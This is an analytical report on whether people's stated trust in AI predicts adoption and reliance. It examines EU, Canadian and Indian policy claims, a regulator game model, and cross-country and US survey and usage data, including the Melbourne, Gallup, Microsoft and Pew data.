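# Do surveyed levels of trust in AI predict adoption and reliance?

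## The claim that trust drives AI adoption, and what would test it

Surveys of trust in artificial intelligence (AI) ask people how willing they are to depend on AI systems, the companies that build them, or the answers the systems give. Governments are interested in the results because many officials believe that people who distrust AI will not use it, and that a country that does not use it will miss out on economic growth. They therefore argue for regulation on the grounds that rules make people trust AI, people who trust AI use it more, and wider use makes the country richer. The first two steps of this argument make up the trust premise. Its supporters mostly back this claim about behavior with polls about feelings.

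### The claim in the words of its supporters

In the February 2020 consultation paper that preceded its AI law, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, claimed that trust drives AI adoption. The opening page of the Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of digital technology. The paper's chapter on regulation, which appears in the Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)65* (2020), names lack of trust as a main factor holding back AI, along with a lack of investment and skills. It adds that a clear regulatory framework would build trust among consumers and businesses "and therefore speed up the uptake of the technology".

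The idea is older than the paper. The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, justifies strong enforcement partly on the grounds that the digital economy needs trust to grow. In 2017 Andrus Ansip, a vice-president of the European Commission, defended a companion privacy law more bluntly: "Without trust, people will not use digital services." In *Why Stronger Privacy Regulations Do Not Spur Increased Internet Use*, McQuinn and Castro (2018), analysts at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, collected his remark and similar ones from the World Bank, the OECD and three American administrations. They complained that virtually none of these statements came with evidence.

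The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes a more limited claim. Its first recital, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 1*, and its first article, in the European Commission's *Article 1*, both list the uptake of trustworthy AI among the law's purposes, but neither states that the rules will raise trust or that trust will raise uptake. The causal argument appears in papers related to the law.

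The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) states the claim directly: "Trust makes adoption possible." The strategy promises rules and safeguards that build trust, and it calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on deeper use of AI. As evidence, it cites an international survey in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. But it also puts Canada 15th in the world for the share of individuals who use AI. The two rankings may not cover the same countries, and the strategy distinguishes first adoption, which it says has happened, from confident everyday use, which it says has not. Still, a country that ranks near the bottom on trust and fairly high on use is weak evidence that low trust holds people back.

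Indian officials evidently believe that trust drives AI use, but not that a large new statute is the way to build it. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) list trust as the first of seven principles and state that without it the benefits of AI "will not be realised at scale". The third principle is innovation over restraint, and the guidelines conclude that existing law can deal with many of the risks.

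### Why buyers might hold back

The premise has a respectable economic case behind it, which goes back to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the market for "lemons", the American word for bad used cars. Suppose that half of the AI tools on sale to small firms are good and half are bad. A good tool is worth €100 to a buyer and costs €70 to supply, while a bad one is worth €20 and costs €10. Buyers cannot tell them apart before they pay, so they offer no more than the average value, €60. At that price the makers of good tools lose money and withdraw. Buyers realise that only bad tools remain, and the price drops to €20 at most. Nobody buys a good tool, even though each one is worth more to a buyer than it costs to supply.

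A credible regulator can repair such a market. If inspectors can tell good tools from bad and buyers believe the inspectors, good tools sell again at some price between €70 and €100, provided that inspection and compliance cost less than the €30 difference. The buyers who held back were behaving sensibly. A campaign to raise their confidence without any inspection would have helped only the sellers of bad tools. The argument is also weaker where buyers can judge quality for themselves. Someone who can try a chatbot for free and check its answers needs less assurance than a hospital buying a diagnostic system.

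The European Commission reasoned along these lines in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. It argued that citizens who see AI endanger safety or infringe rights will be reluctant to accept it, and that businesses with reluctant customers will invest less and hesitate to offer new services that depend on establishing credibility first. The Commission thought the problem was worst for small and medium-sized firms, because they lack a famous brand to reassure customers. This fits the lemons argument, since a brand is a private substitute for inspection. But in the company survey that the Commission cited, large companies were more likely than smaller ones to see distrust as a problem. Only 34% of large companies said that a lack of trust among citizens was not an obstacle to adopting AI, compared with 41% to 43% of smaller ones. Most of the remaining support for the link between distrust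 and slow uptake is opinion polling. For instance, about 56% of consumers in nine member states had low trust in the authorities' ability to control AI. The Commission did not compare AI use between trusting and distrustful respondents.

### A model in which regulators can shirk

The lemons argument assumes a diligent regulator. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and modelled regulation as a game between users, developers and regulators. A user either trusts an AI system and adopts it, or does neither. A developer either follows the safety rules, which costs money, or ignores them. A regulator either enforces the rules, which also costs money, or cuts corners. Within each group, players copy peers who are doing better, so profitable behaviour spreads.

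A user who adopts a safe system gains a benefit, b. A user who adopts an unsafe one gets ε × b, where ε is at most 1 and may be negative, in which case the system does the user harm. A user who stays away gets nothing. If a share y of developers comply, the average gain from trusting is

b × [y + ε × (1 − y)]

and trust pays when this is above zero. If ε is positive it always pays, since even a shoddy product beats no product. If ε is −1, so that an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good, trust pays only when more than half of developers comply. At −3 the threshold is three quarters.

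Developers, for their part, comply when

u × x × z > c

Here u is the penalty for breaking the rules, x is the share of users who trust, z is the share of regulators who enforce, and c is the extra cost of building safely. Alalawi and colleagues set u = 1.5 and c = 0.5 in their simulations, so x × z has to exceed one third.

In the basic version of the game, regulators receive their funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not anyone enforces the rules. Enforcement can only lose them money, so they never enforce, however severe the penalty on paper. Developers then have no reason to comply, and the outcome depends entirely on ε. If ε is positive, everybody adopts AI even though it is unsafe and not effectively regulated. If ε is negative, nobody adopts it.

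Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a reward for regulators who catch offenders. Once developers behave, regulators have no offenders to catch and lose the reward, so they relax and unsafe products return, in a cycle that can repeat without end. In simulations with finite populations, the reward made no difference for very risky systems, which users continued to avoid. The second remedy was to let users see each regulator's record and trust only those with good records, so that a regulator's funding depended on doing the job. When enforcement cost 0.5 against funding of 4, this could lead to full trust, active regulators and safe products, even for risky systems. When enforcement cost 5, more than the funding it brought in, the remedy failed for risky systems. It also reduced adoption of low-risk systems below its earlier level, because users now refused unapproved products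 that would have been worth having.

Even in Alalawi and colleagues' model, regulation raises trust only under fairly specific conditions, and discerning users sometimes adopt less. The model cannot show whether trust leads to use, because they assumed that it does by treating trusting and adopting as a single move.

### Attitudes and behaviour

In practice, people use some things they distrust and ignore others they trust. McQuinn and Castro give the example of social media. In a 2014 Gallup survey about the security of personal information, 2% of Americans expressed trust in social networking websites. That same year, 62% of American adults reported using social media.

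The usual distinction between trust and reliance comes from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of research on automation. They treated trust as, roughly, the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something, and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, habit and the lack of an alternative. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction and point out that a person may have to rely on a system they trust very little.

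Stated trust is how willing people say they are, in a survey, to depend on AI, its makers or its answers. Adoption is whether a person or firm uses AI at all, and how often. Reliance is acting on what the AI produces, for example by following its advice or accepting its work unchecked. A programmer who asks a chatbot for code every day and rewrites most of it has adopted AI but relies on it little. Trustworthiness is how much an AI system deserves people's dependence, whatever they think of it.

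Policy papers tend to conflate stated trust with trustworthiness. In consecutive sentences of its White Paper, the Commission hoped that people can trust digital technology and then claimed that trustworthiness is a condition of its uptake. But people can report high trust in a bad system and low trust in a good one. Researchers also measure trust in many ways. McQuinn and Castro cite a 2011 analysis that found 129 measures of trust in 171 papers, so two surveys that both report "trust in AI" may have asked about quite different things.

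The goal should be calibrated reliance, which Raees and Papangelis call appropriate reliance. It means following AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. A general rise in trust would probably reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so a government might raise trust without improving people's decisions.

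### The premise as an equation

The trust premise has two links. The first runs from regulation to trust, and the second from trust to use. A rule can also change use by routes that have nothing to do with trust. These direct effects of regulation include compliance costs and delayed products, which lower use, and better products, which raise it. Put together:

change in adoption = (effect of the rule on trust × effect of trust on use) + direct effects of the rule

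Suppose a rule raised the share of people who trust AI by 5 percentage points, and trusting AI made a person 20 points more likely to use it. Out of every 100 people, five would come to trust AI, and on average one of those five would start using it as a result. The rule would add 1 point of adoption (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01) before counting its direct effects. If it also delayed a popular product and that lowered adoption by 2 points, adoption would fall by 1 point overall, even though the rule raised trust and trust raised adoption, just as supporters of the premise said.

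The two links multiply, so two moderate effects make a small one, and if either link is zero, the trust route adds nothing. In the same hypothetical country, a rule that persuaded every sceptic to trust AI could raise adoption by at most 20 points. The 20 points must also hold for the people whose minds the rule changes. If those people are mostly retired and have no use for AI, the population average will overstate the rule's effect.

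Officials have tended to quantify the costs of regulating AI but not the benefits. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates compliance costs at as much as 4% to 5% of investment in high-risk AI, with perhaps another 2% to 5% for verification. It lists greater trust among customers as a benefit but gives no figure for it.

McQuinn and Castro's objection to privacy regulation fits the equation fairly well. They accept that some minimum of protection can raise use, and they give the example of aviation safety rules, which they say have helped people feel comfortable flying. Past that minimum, they argue, further rules add little trust but still add cost, so use first rises with regulation and then declines. In 2018 they thought the United States had already reached a reasonable minimum and the GDPR went well beyond it. This dispute is about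 the size of the terms, so nobody can resolve it by showing that trust matters to some extent, which McQuinn and Castro already accept.

### Four tests that can disagree

Researchers can look for the second link in four ways. They can ask whether countries with more trust in AI use it more, whether use rises when trust rises over time, or whether people who trust AI use it more than others in the same country at the same time. They can also ask whether raising a person's trust causes that person to use AI more. The premise is true only if the answer to this last question is yes, but people often answer one of the others instead.

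The first three can easily give different signs. Here are two invented countries, each observed in two years:

| Country and year | Share who trust AI | Use among those who trust | Use among the rest | Overall use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, year 1 | 40% | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| A, year 2 | 30% | 75% | 55% | 61% |
| B, year 1 | 70% | 30% | 10% | 24% |
| B, year 2 | 60% | 45% | 25% | 37% |

Trust and use are positively related among individuals. In both countries and both years, people who trust AI are 20 percentage points more likely to use it than people who don't. The relation across countries is negative, since B has more trust and less use, perhaps because A is richer and has more office jobs where AI is useful. The relation over time is also negative, with trust falling by 10 points in each country while use rises by 13. The tools improved between the two years, and use rose by 15 points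 both among people who trust AI and among those who don't.

The second link could still be real in this example. Suppose the whole 20-point gap is causal. Then the 10-point fall in trust lowered use by 2 points in each country, and without that fall use would have grown by 15 points instead of 13. Someone who looked only at the trend would wrongly conclude that trust is irrelevant, and someone who compared only the two countries might wrongly conclude that trust does harm.

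The 20-point gap in the example is equally compatible with trust having no effect on use. People who enjoy gadgets might both trust AI and use it, or using AI might make people trust it. There is some reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) reported that 26% of weekly AI users in Britain saw AI as a risk to society, against 56% of non-users. They describe a spiral in which trust leads to use and use leads to trust. If they are right, part of any gap in use between trusting and distrustful people exists because use raises trust, and a regulator who raised trust would increase use by less than the gap suggests. They adjusted a related comparison for demographic differences, which helps address some rival explanations but cannot establish whether trust or use came first.

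To find out whether trust causes adoption, researchers need something that changes trust without changing anything else that affects adoption. In an experiment, they can randomly assign people to receive some reassurance about an AI system, keep the system the same, and record whether and how people use it. Laws are not randomly assigned, so the nearest equivalent for regulation is usually difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in a similar unregulated group over the same period. If use rose by 6 points where a law applied and by 8 points where it did not, the estimate is that the law reduced use by 2 points, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This is an estimate of the law's total effect, which combines any effect through trust with the law's direct effects on use. To separate the two, a researcher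 would also have to find out whether the law changed trust, and how much of the change in use came from that.

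## Comparing countries: where trust is high and where AI is used

The best survey evidence for the trust premise comes from the University of Melbourne. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They used online panels of about a thousand people per country, which mostly matched the national population on age, gender and region. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the work.

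Gillespie and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, for instance by relying on its output or giving it personal data, in the expectation that it will work well. Each respondent answered questions about one randomly chosen subject: generative AI (chatbots and similar tools), AI that helps doctors, AI that helps employers choose staff, or AI in general. On average, 46% were at least somewhat willing to trust it, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. 66% reported intentionally using AI at least every few months, which the researchers counted as regular use. So at least 20% of respondents used AI regularly without being willing to trust the AI they were asked about.

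This may be partly because about half of the sample was asked about trust in AI used in hospitals or hiring, where somebody else operates it, while the question about use concerned tools that people choose for themselves. Also, about 65% of respondents agreed that AI gives accurate and helpful output, but only 52% agreed that it is safe and ethically sound. A person can reasonably use a tool because they think it is accurate and helpful, without also believing that it is safe and ethically sound.

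### Trust and use in the same survey

On these figures, people use AI more in countries where more of them trust it. In emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI and 80% used it regularly. In advanced economies, 39% were willing to trust it and 58% used it regularly. The six countries with the most trust (Nigeria, India, Egypt, China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia) also reported the most use.

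Across all 47 countries, the rank correlation between average trust in AI and regular use is 0.85. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Among the 30 advanced economies alone it is still 0.73, so the gap between rich and poor countries does not fully explain the relationship. Exceptions include Hungary, where people trust AI about as much as Koreans do but use it less (50% against 61%), and Lithuania, where trust is fairly low but use is 69%. But few claims about public attitudes have country-level support this strong, and people who argue that trust predicts adoption can reasonably cite it.

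The pattern also holds among individuals, but it is weaker. The correlation between a person's trust in AI and how often they use it is 0.48, which means differences in trust account for about 23% of the variation in use (0.48² = 0.23). Gillespie and colleagues reported this correlation for the whole sample, so some of it probably reflects differences between countries rather than between people in the same country.

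### What the statistical model predicts

Gillespie and colleagues also looked at what lies behind trust, using structural equation modelling. This technique combines several survey questions into a single score for each underlying attitude, and then estimates how strongly each attitude predicts others along paths that the researchers have drawn in advance. Their model has four predictors of trust. The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

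| Predictor | Coefficient for trust |
|---|---|
| Belief that laws and safeguards are adequate, and confidence in the institutions using AI | 0.62 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.11 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 |

A person one standard deviation higher on the institutional score would, other things equal, be 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust. Trust predicts acceptance of AI with a coefficient of 0.43. The institutional score therefore has an indirect effect of 0.27 on acceptance through trust (0.62 × 0.43), as well as a direct effect of 0.17. The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust and 72% of the variation in acceptance.

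These numbers are large for survey research, and they are in the direction regulators hope for. Confidence in institutions matters far more than fear of the risks, which suggests that a government might do better to offer credible safeguards than to play down the dangers.

But the outcome is how far respondents said they "accept/approve" of an application of AI, not whether they use it. Someone can approve of AI in hospitals without ever using a chatbot. Gillespie and colleagues reported only simple correlations for use, such as 0.45 between use and the belief that regulation is adequate. They also warned against inferring causes from the model, since all the answers came from the same people at the same time.

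The institutional score is also an imprecise measure of regulation. It combines views of the law with confidence in universities, hospitals, governments and technology companies. One of its items measures whether respondents think there are enough safeguards to make them feel comfortable with the use of AI, which is close to measuring trust again. In India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, most people thought current safeguards were adequate, and most also thought there was too much regulation. They may have given both answers because they generally like AI and the people who run it, which could also explain their high trust and acceptance.

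The respondents also cannot have been reacting to much actual law, since 83% were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. People in countries covered by the EU's AI Act were no more aware of regulation, and no more satisfied with it, than people in other advanced economies. This is a weak test of the Act, since its first obligations applied only in February 2025, after the survey closed. Still, a law that most people have never heard of cannot do much to reassure them. When Gillespie and colleagues described the safeguards, 84% agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its responsible use. But respondents were predicting how they would feel, and few had a reason to disagree.

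### Unchecked use, and the change since 2022

The employees in the sample rely on AI more than the low trust figures would suggest, and many seem to rely on it too much. Two in three reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Almost half admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. People who used AI more often at work were more likely to use it carelessly. Workers may well underreport this behavior, so the true figures could be higher.

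An earlier wave of the survey covered seventeen of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Over the next two years, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Employees' use of AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that experience made people more aware of AI's limitations. The trust comparison leaves out generative AI, which the 2022 wave did not cover, and the two waves sampled different people.

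The fall in average trust does not refute the premise, because better tools could have raised use anyway. A fairer test is to compare countries, and use did not grow most where trust held up best. Across the 17 countries, the rank correlation between the change in willingness to rely on AI and the change in employees' use is practically zero (−0.02). In Finland average trust did not change and use rose by 1 percentage point, while in Canada trust fell by 0.4 points on the seven-point scale and use rose by 24 percentage points. The sample of countries is small, and use had little room to grow in China and India, where 89% of employees already used AI in 2022. Even so, the changes in trust and use show no sign of the strong relation found between their levels.

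### Gallup's World Poll

A newer survey by Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, will eventually cover 140 countries. In September, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presented results for the first 37. Interviewers spoke to about 1,000 people in each country between April and July (Begeek, *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets*, 2026). In 34 of the 37, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026).

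Gallup measured only trust in AI to provide accurate information, which is narrower than what the Melbourne team measured. More frequent users generally trusted AI more. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, quoted Gallup's conclusion that the strength and consistency of this relationship suggest a connection between trust and adoption. Gallup added that the survey cannot show whether trust leads to use, use builds trust, or both, which Diego-Rosell described to Gault as "the biggest unanswered question".

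Several rich Western countries combine heavy AI use with fear of it, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". The Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry, and Begeek reports that 68% of daily users in the United States said they were worried. But worry is different from distrust. Someone may rely on a chatbot's answers and still fear for their children's jobs, so worried users are only weak evidence against a link between trust and use.

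Egypt was the third country where negative feelings prevailed, along with the United States and Palestine. This is surprising because 71% of Egyptians in the Melbourne survey were willing to trust AI, and they were among the most optimistic respondents. Gallup asked a different question more than a year later, which may partly explain the gap, and Diego-Rosell thinks that general stress in a country may affect how people feel about AI. The Melbourne sample was also unusual, because 82% of the Egyptians in it had a university degree.

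### Trust against measured use

Usage data offer a check on survey answers. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given quarter. According to *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised activity on its own platforms, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. The latest edition, as summarised in *微软报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts worldwide use at 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The average was 28.8% in the richer countries that Microsoft calls the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. This reverses the Melbourne result, in which emerging economies led by 22 points.

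The table shows the Melbourne averages for trust and both measures of use for ten countries, with ranks in brackets. The measured figures are for the first quarter of 2026, except Britain's, which is somewhat older.

| Country | Average trust (out of 7) | Say they use AI regularly | Measured use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 4.8 (1) | 91% (1) | 70.1% (1) |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.6 (2) | 88% (2) | about 27–30% (9) |
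| Norway | 4.4 (3) | 71% (4) | 48.6% (3) |
| Singapore | 4.3 (4) | 73% (3) | 63.4% (2) |
| South Korea | 4.1 (5) | 61% (5) | 37.1% (6) |
| United Kingdom | 3.9 (6) | 52% (8) | about 35% (7) |
| United States | 3.8 (7) | 53% (7) | 31.3% (8) |
| Ireland | 3.7 (8) | 56% (6) | 48.4% (4) |
| France | 3.5 (9.5) | 51% (9) | 47.8% (5) |
| Japan | 3.5 (9.5) | 50% (10) | 22.5% (10) |

Microsoft gives the figures for the Emirates, Norway, Singapore, Ireland and France, and 凤凰网 gives those for South Korea and Japan. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) gives the American figure, and the Economics Observatory gives the British one. Saudi Arabia's figure is a range inferred from its rank. It ranked 30th in the first quarter, when only 26 economies exceeded 30%, and rose to 25th in the second, when no economy gained more than South Korea's 3.5 points.

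With n countries, and d the difference between a country's two ranks, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For trust and stated use, the squared rank differences sum to 10.5, which gives a correlation of 1 − 63/990 = 0.94. For trust and measured use, they sum to 92.5, which gives 1 − 555/990 = 0.44. The second correlation is still positive, but with ten countries it would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Most of the drop comes from Saudi Arabia, which ranks much higher on trust than on measured use, and from France and Ireland, which rank much lower on trust than on measured use.

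These ten countries are a poor sample of the world, because eight are advanced economies and the other two are oil-rich Gulf states. The four most trusting countries in the Melbourne survey, Nigeria, India, China and Egypt, are missing. If measured use in all four were close to the Global South average of 16.2%, they would rank highest for trust and lowest for use, and adding them would lower the correlation to about −0.45. The result would be about the same as long as all four were below Japan's 22.5%. So the sign of the correlation can depend on whether the sample includes populous emerging economies, and on whether researchers ask people about their use or measure it.

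### Why the two measures disagree

Online panels in poorer countries leave out the people least likely to use AI. In the Melbourne survey, 87% of respondents in India and 78% in Nigeria had a university degree. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples in emerging economies were better educated than the population. They report that the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education, but this adjustment cannot account for people who are not online. They also say that finding out which countries lead in adoption would require a different method from an attitude survey.

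Surveying only people who are online can reverse the ranking of two countries. Suppose each country has 100 adults. In the poorer one, 40 are online and 36 of them use AI. In the richer one, 95 are online and 50 of them use AI. An online survey would find 90% use in the poorer country and 53% in the richer one, but the figures among all adults are 36% and 50%. In the Melbourne data, people with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust AI as people with low incomes, so a panel of well-off graduates will probably overstate a poor country's trust as well as its use.

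Respondents may also mean different things by "using AI". When Charles Lau and Alvin Nugroho tested Gallup's questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, most took AI to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called any AI tool "ChatGPT". They explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that an abstract definition confused people, so Gallup named specific tools and tasks. Gillespie and colleagues had used a fairly abstract definition, adapted from the OECD's, though they told respondents to leave out AI that works in the background, as in email filters. "Daily" use was also ambiguous, because it covered both people who open a chatbot once a day and people who use one constantly.

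Usage percentages also depend on who is counted. Gault reports that a median of 43% of people across Gallup's 37 countries use AI every day, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's estimate that 18.8% of the world's working-age adults used it at all in a quarter. The difference may arise partly because Gallup's figure covers only 37 countries. Gallup also doesn't ask people who have never heard of AI about their use of it, so the 43% may be a share only of people who have heard of it.

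Microsoft's estimates are also imperfect. Most Americans are online, yet the Economics Observatory cites a survey backed by the Federal Reserve in which 55% of American adults used AI tools, close to the Melbourne figure and far above Microsoft's. Either people overstate their use or Microsoft misses some users. Its estimates are least reliable where the Melbourne samples are also weakest. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa are assigned their region's average and that coverage of parts of China is limited.

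Differences in income would distort the comparison even if the data were perfect. Richer countries have better internet access and more office work, both of which raise AI use, but their people report less trust in AI. Income could therefore make the worldwide correlation between trust and measured use negative even if trust encourages use, as with the invented countries A and B. It is better to compare countries with similar incomes and internet access. The eight advanced economies in the table come closest to this, and among them the correlation is a little under 0.6. This supports the premise, but eight countries are too few to rule out chance, and the result is equally consistent with use building trust.

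## Trust and chatbot use in the United States, 2023 to 2026

Income and internet access distort comparisons between countries, but they change little within one country over a few years. The United States is a good place to look at trends because at least eight polling organisations have asked Americans about AI more than once since 2023. Almost all found that use rose. Their findings on trust differ, largely because they asked about different things.

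### How fast use has grown

Gallup, which has the longest series, asks employees how often they use AI in their jobs. In 2023, 21% used it at least occasionally (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that the share who used it at least a few times a year reached half in February 2026, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 53% in August. Daily use at work doubled from 8% in the second quarter of 2025 (Kemp, 2026) to 16% by August 2026.

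The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of adults used chatbots in February 2026 and about a quarter used them daily. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%. Pew changed its question between the two surveys. The earlier version asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which also counts those who tried one once and gave up, so the true rise may be larger.

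Other surveys also show AI use rising. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, shows that the share of adults who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), for the polling company Morning Consult, shows that chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in July 2026. The Rutgers team did not draw a random sample, so its trend is probably more reliable than its levels.

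The one exception is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which researchers interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July 2026. Across the full samples, the share who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Sampling error alone probably cannot explain this, and neither can school holidays, since near-daily use fell in every age group, including people over 65. But employees surveyed by Gallup used AI more over roughly the same months, and one decline in one panel is weak evidence against several years of growth.

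### What the trust questions asked

Three more pollsters have asked the same questions about trust or expected harm more than once. Quinnipiac University (2026) polls by telephone, while AP-NORC (2026), a joint research centre of the Associated Press and NORC, polls mostly online. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports annual research with Bentley University. The table groups the main results by question topic.

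| Subject | Question | Source | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Not confident that AI information is reliable and factual | AP-NORC | 64% (2024) | 49% (2026) |
| Accuracy | Can trust AI information most or almost all of the time | Quinnipiac University | 22% (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) |
| Conduct | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
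| Conduct | Average net trust in ten AI brands | Laughlin | 6.2 points (January 2025) | 8.5 points (April 2026) |
| Conduct | Confident that AI will act in the public interest | Rutgers | about 46% (late 2024) | 46% (mid-2026) |
| Effects | AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Effects | AI will do more to hurt society than to help it | AP-NORC | 44% (2025) | 52% (2026) |
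| Effects | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Unspecified | Do not trust AI at all | Laughlin | 27% (August 2025) | 36% (May 2026) |

Expectations of harm have clearly risen over the past year or so, but from a low point. Gallup's 39% is close to the 40% it found in 2023. *Americans are using AI, but they still don't trust it* (Lee, 2025) likewise found no lasting change in fear over 14 rounds of polling by the firm Conjointly, which ended in December 2025.

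Average trust in AI brands doubled to about 12 points by October 2025 and then slipped. Chatbot use rose along with trust for most of 2025, as the trust premise would predict, and kept growing after trust fell. The heading in Laughlin's report, "Trust is declining even as usage rises", is accurate only for the period since October, because trust was still higher than in January 2025.

Confidence in regulators, on which the premise depends most, has fallen slightly. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Chatbot use grew by about half over the same period.

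The two series disagree about whether trust in AI's accuracy rose. AP-NORC found a 15-point drop in the share of people who lacked confidence in AI information, while Quinnipiac found no change. The two cover different periods, so some of AP-NORC's improvement may have come before April 2025 or after March 2026. They also group answers differently. Someone who moves from "not very" to "somewhat" confident changes the AP-NORC figure, but the same person might move from "hardly ever" to "only some of the time" in Quinnipiac's poll without affecting the 21%. These differences do not fully explain the disagreement, because Quinnipiac's "hardly ever" group did not shrink either (24% in 2025, 27% in 2026). Still, neither series shows a meaningful fall in trust in AI information.

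News reports often overstate the evidence that trust in AI is declining. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, described trust as declining in an article on the Quinnipiac poll, then corrected the article in October 2026. YouGov called trust in AI "low and declining" based on a single poll in December 2025, in which 25% of respondents thought their trust had fallen over the past year, 21% thought it had risen and 47% thought it was about the same. The poll relied on people's memories of their own attitudes, and a four-point gap among 1,287 people is close to what chance could produce.

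### The kind of trust that matters for use

A person deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question mainly needs to know whether the answer will be good. How the company behaves also matters, especially if the question is private. AI's effect on society matters much less, because one person's decision not to use a chatbot will not change that effect. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may even have an extra reason to learn to use it.

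Trust in a chatbot's accuracy depends on the task. ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information* quotes a 68-year-old from Alabama who thought grammar and words were "concrete" enough for a chatbot but would never trust one with questions about the presidential election.

Differences between the political parties offer a rough test of whether trust affects use. In the Rutgers survey, Democrats' confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and mid-2026, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%, a reversal hidden in the average. If this sort of confidence had much influence on use, Republicans should now use AI noticeably more than Democrats. But in the Annenberg figures for summer 2026, 34% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Trust in the accuracy of AI also differs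 little by party. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 19% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats thought they could trust AI information most or almost all of the time.

The pattern by age is similar but less consistent. Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that people under 50 were twice as likely to use ChatGPT as people over 50 (57% against 28%). Trust in accuracy matches use by age more closely. In the Quinnipiac poll, it falls steadily with age, from 26% among the youngest generation to 15% among baby boomers and 6% among people born before 1946. But NORC found that people aged 30 to 44 trusted AI information less than people over 60 did (42% against 50%), even though they used AI more. Of these attitudes, trust in accuracy is probably the most closely related to the decision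 to use a chatbot, but it falls some way short of determining that decision.

### Most users do trust it, depending on the question

In November 2025 NORC asked the same people how often they used AI in their personal lives and how much they trusted the information it provides. Some or a lot of trust was far more common among frequent users:

| Personal use | Share of adults | Have some or a lot of trust |
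|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% |
| Never | 38% | 20% |

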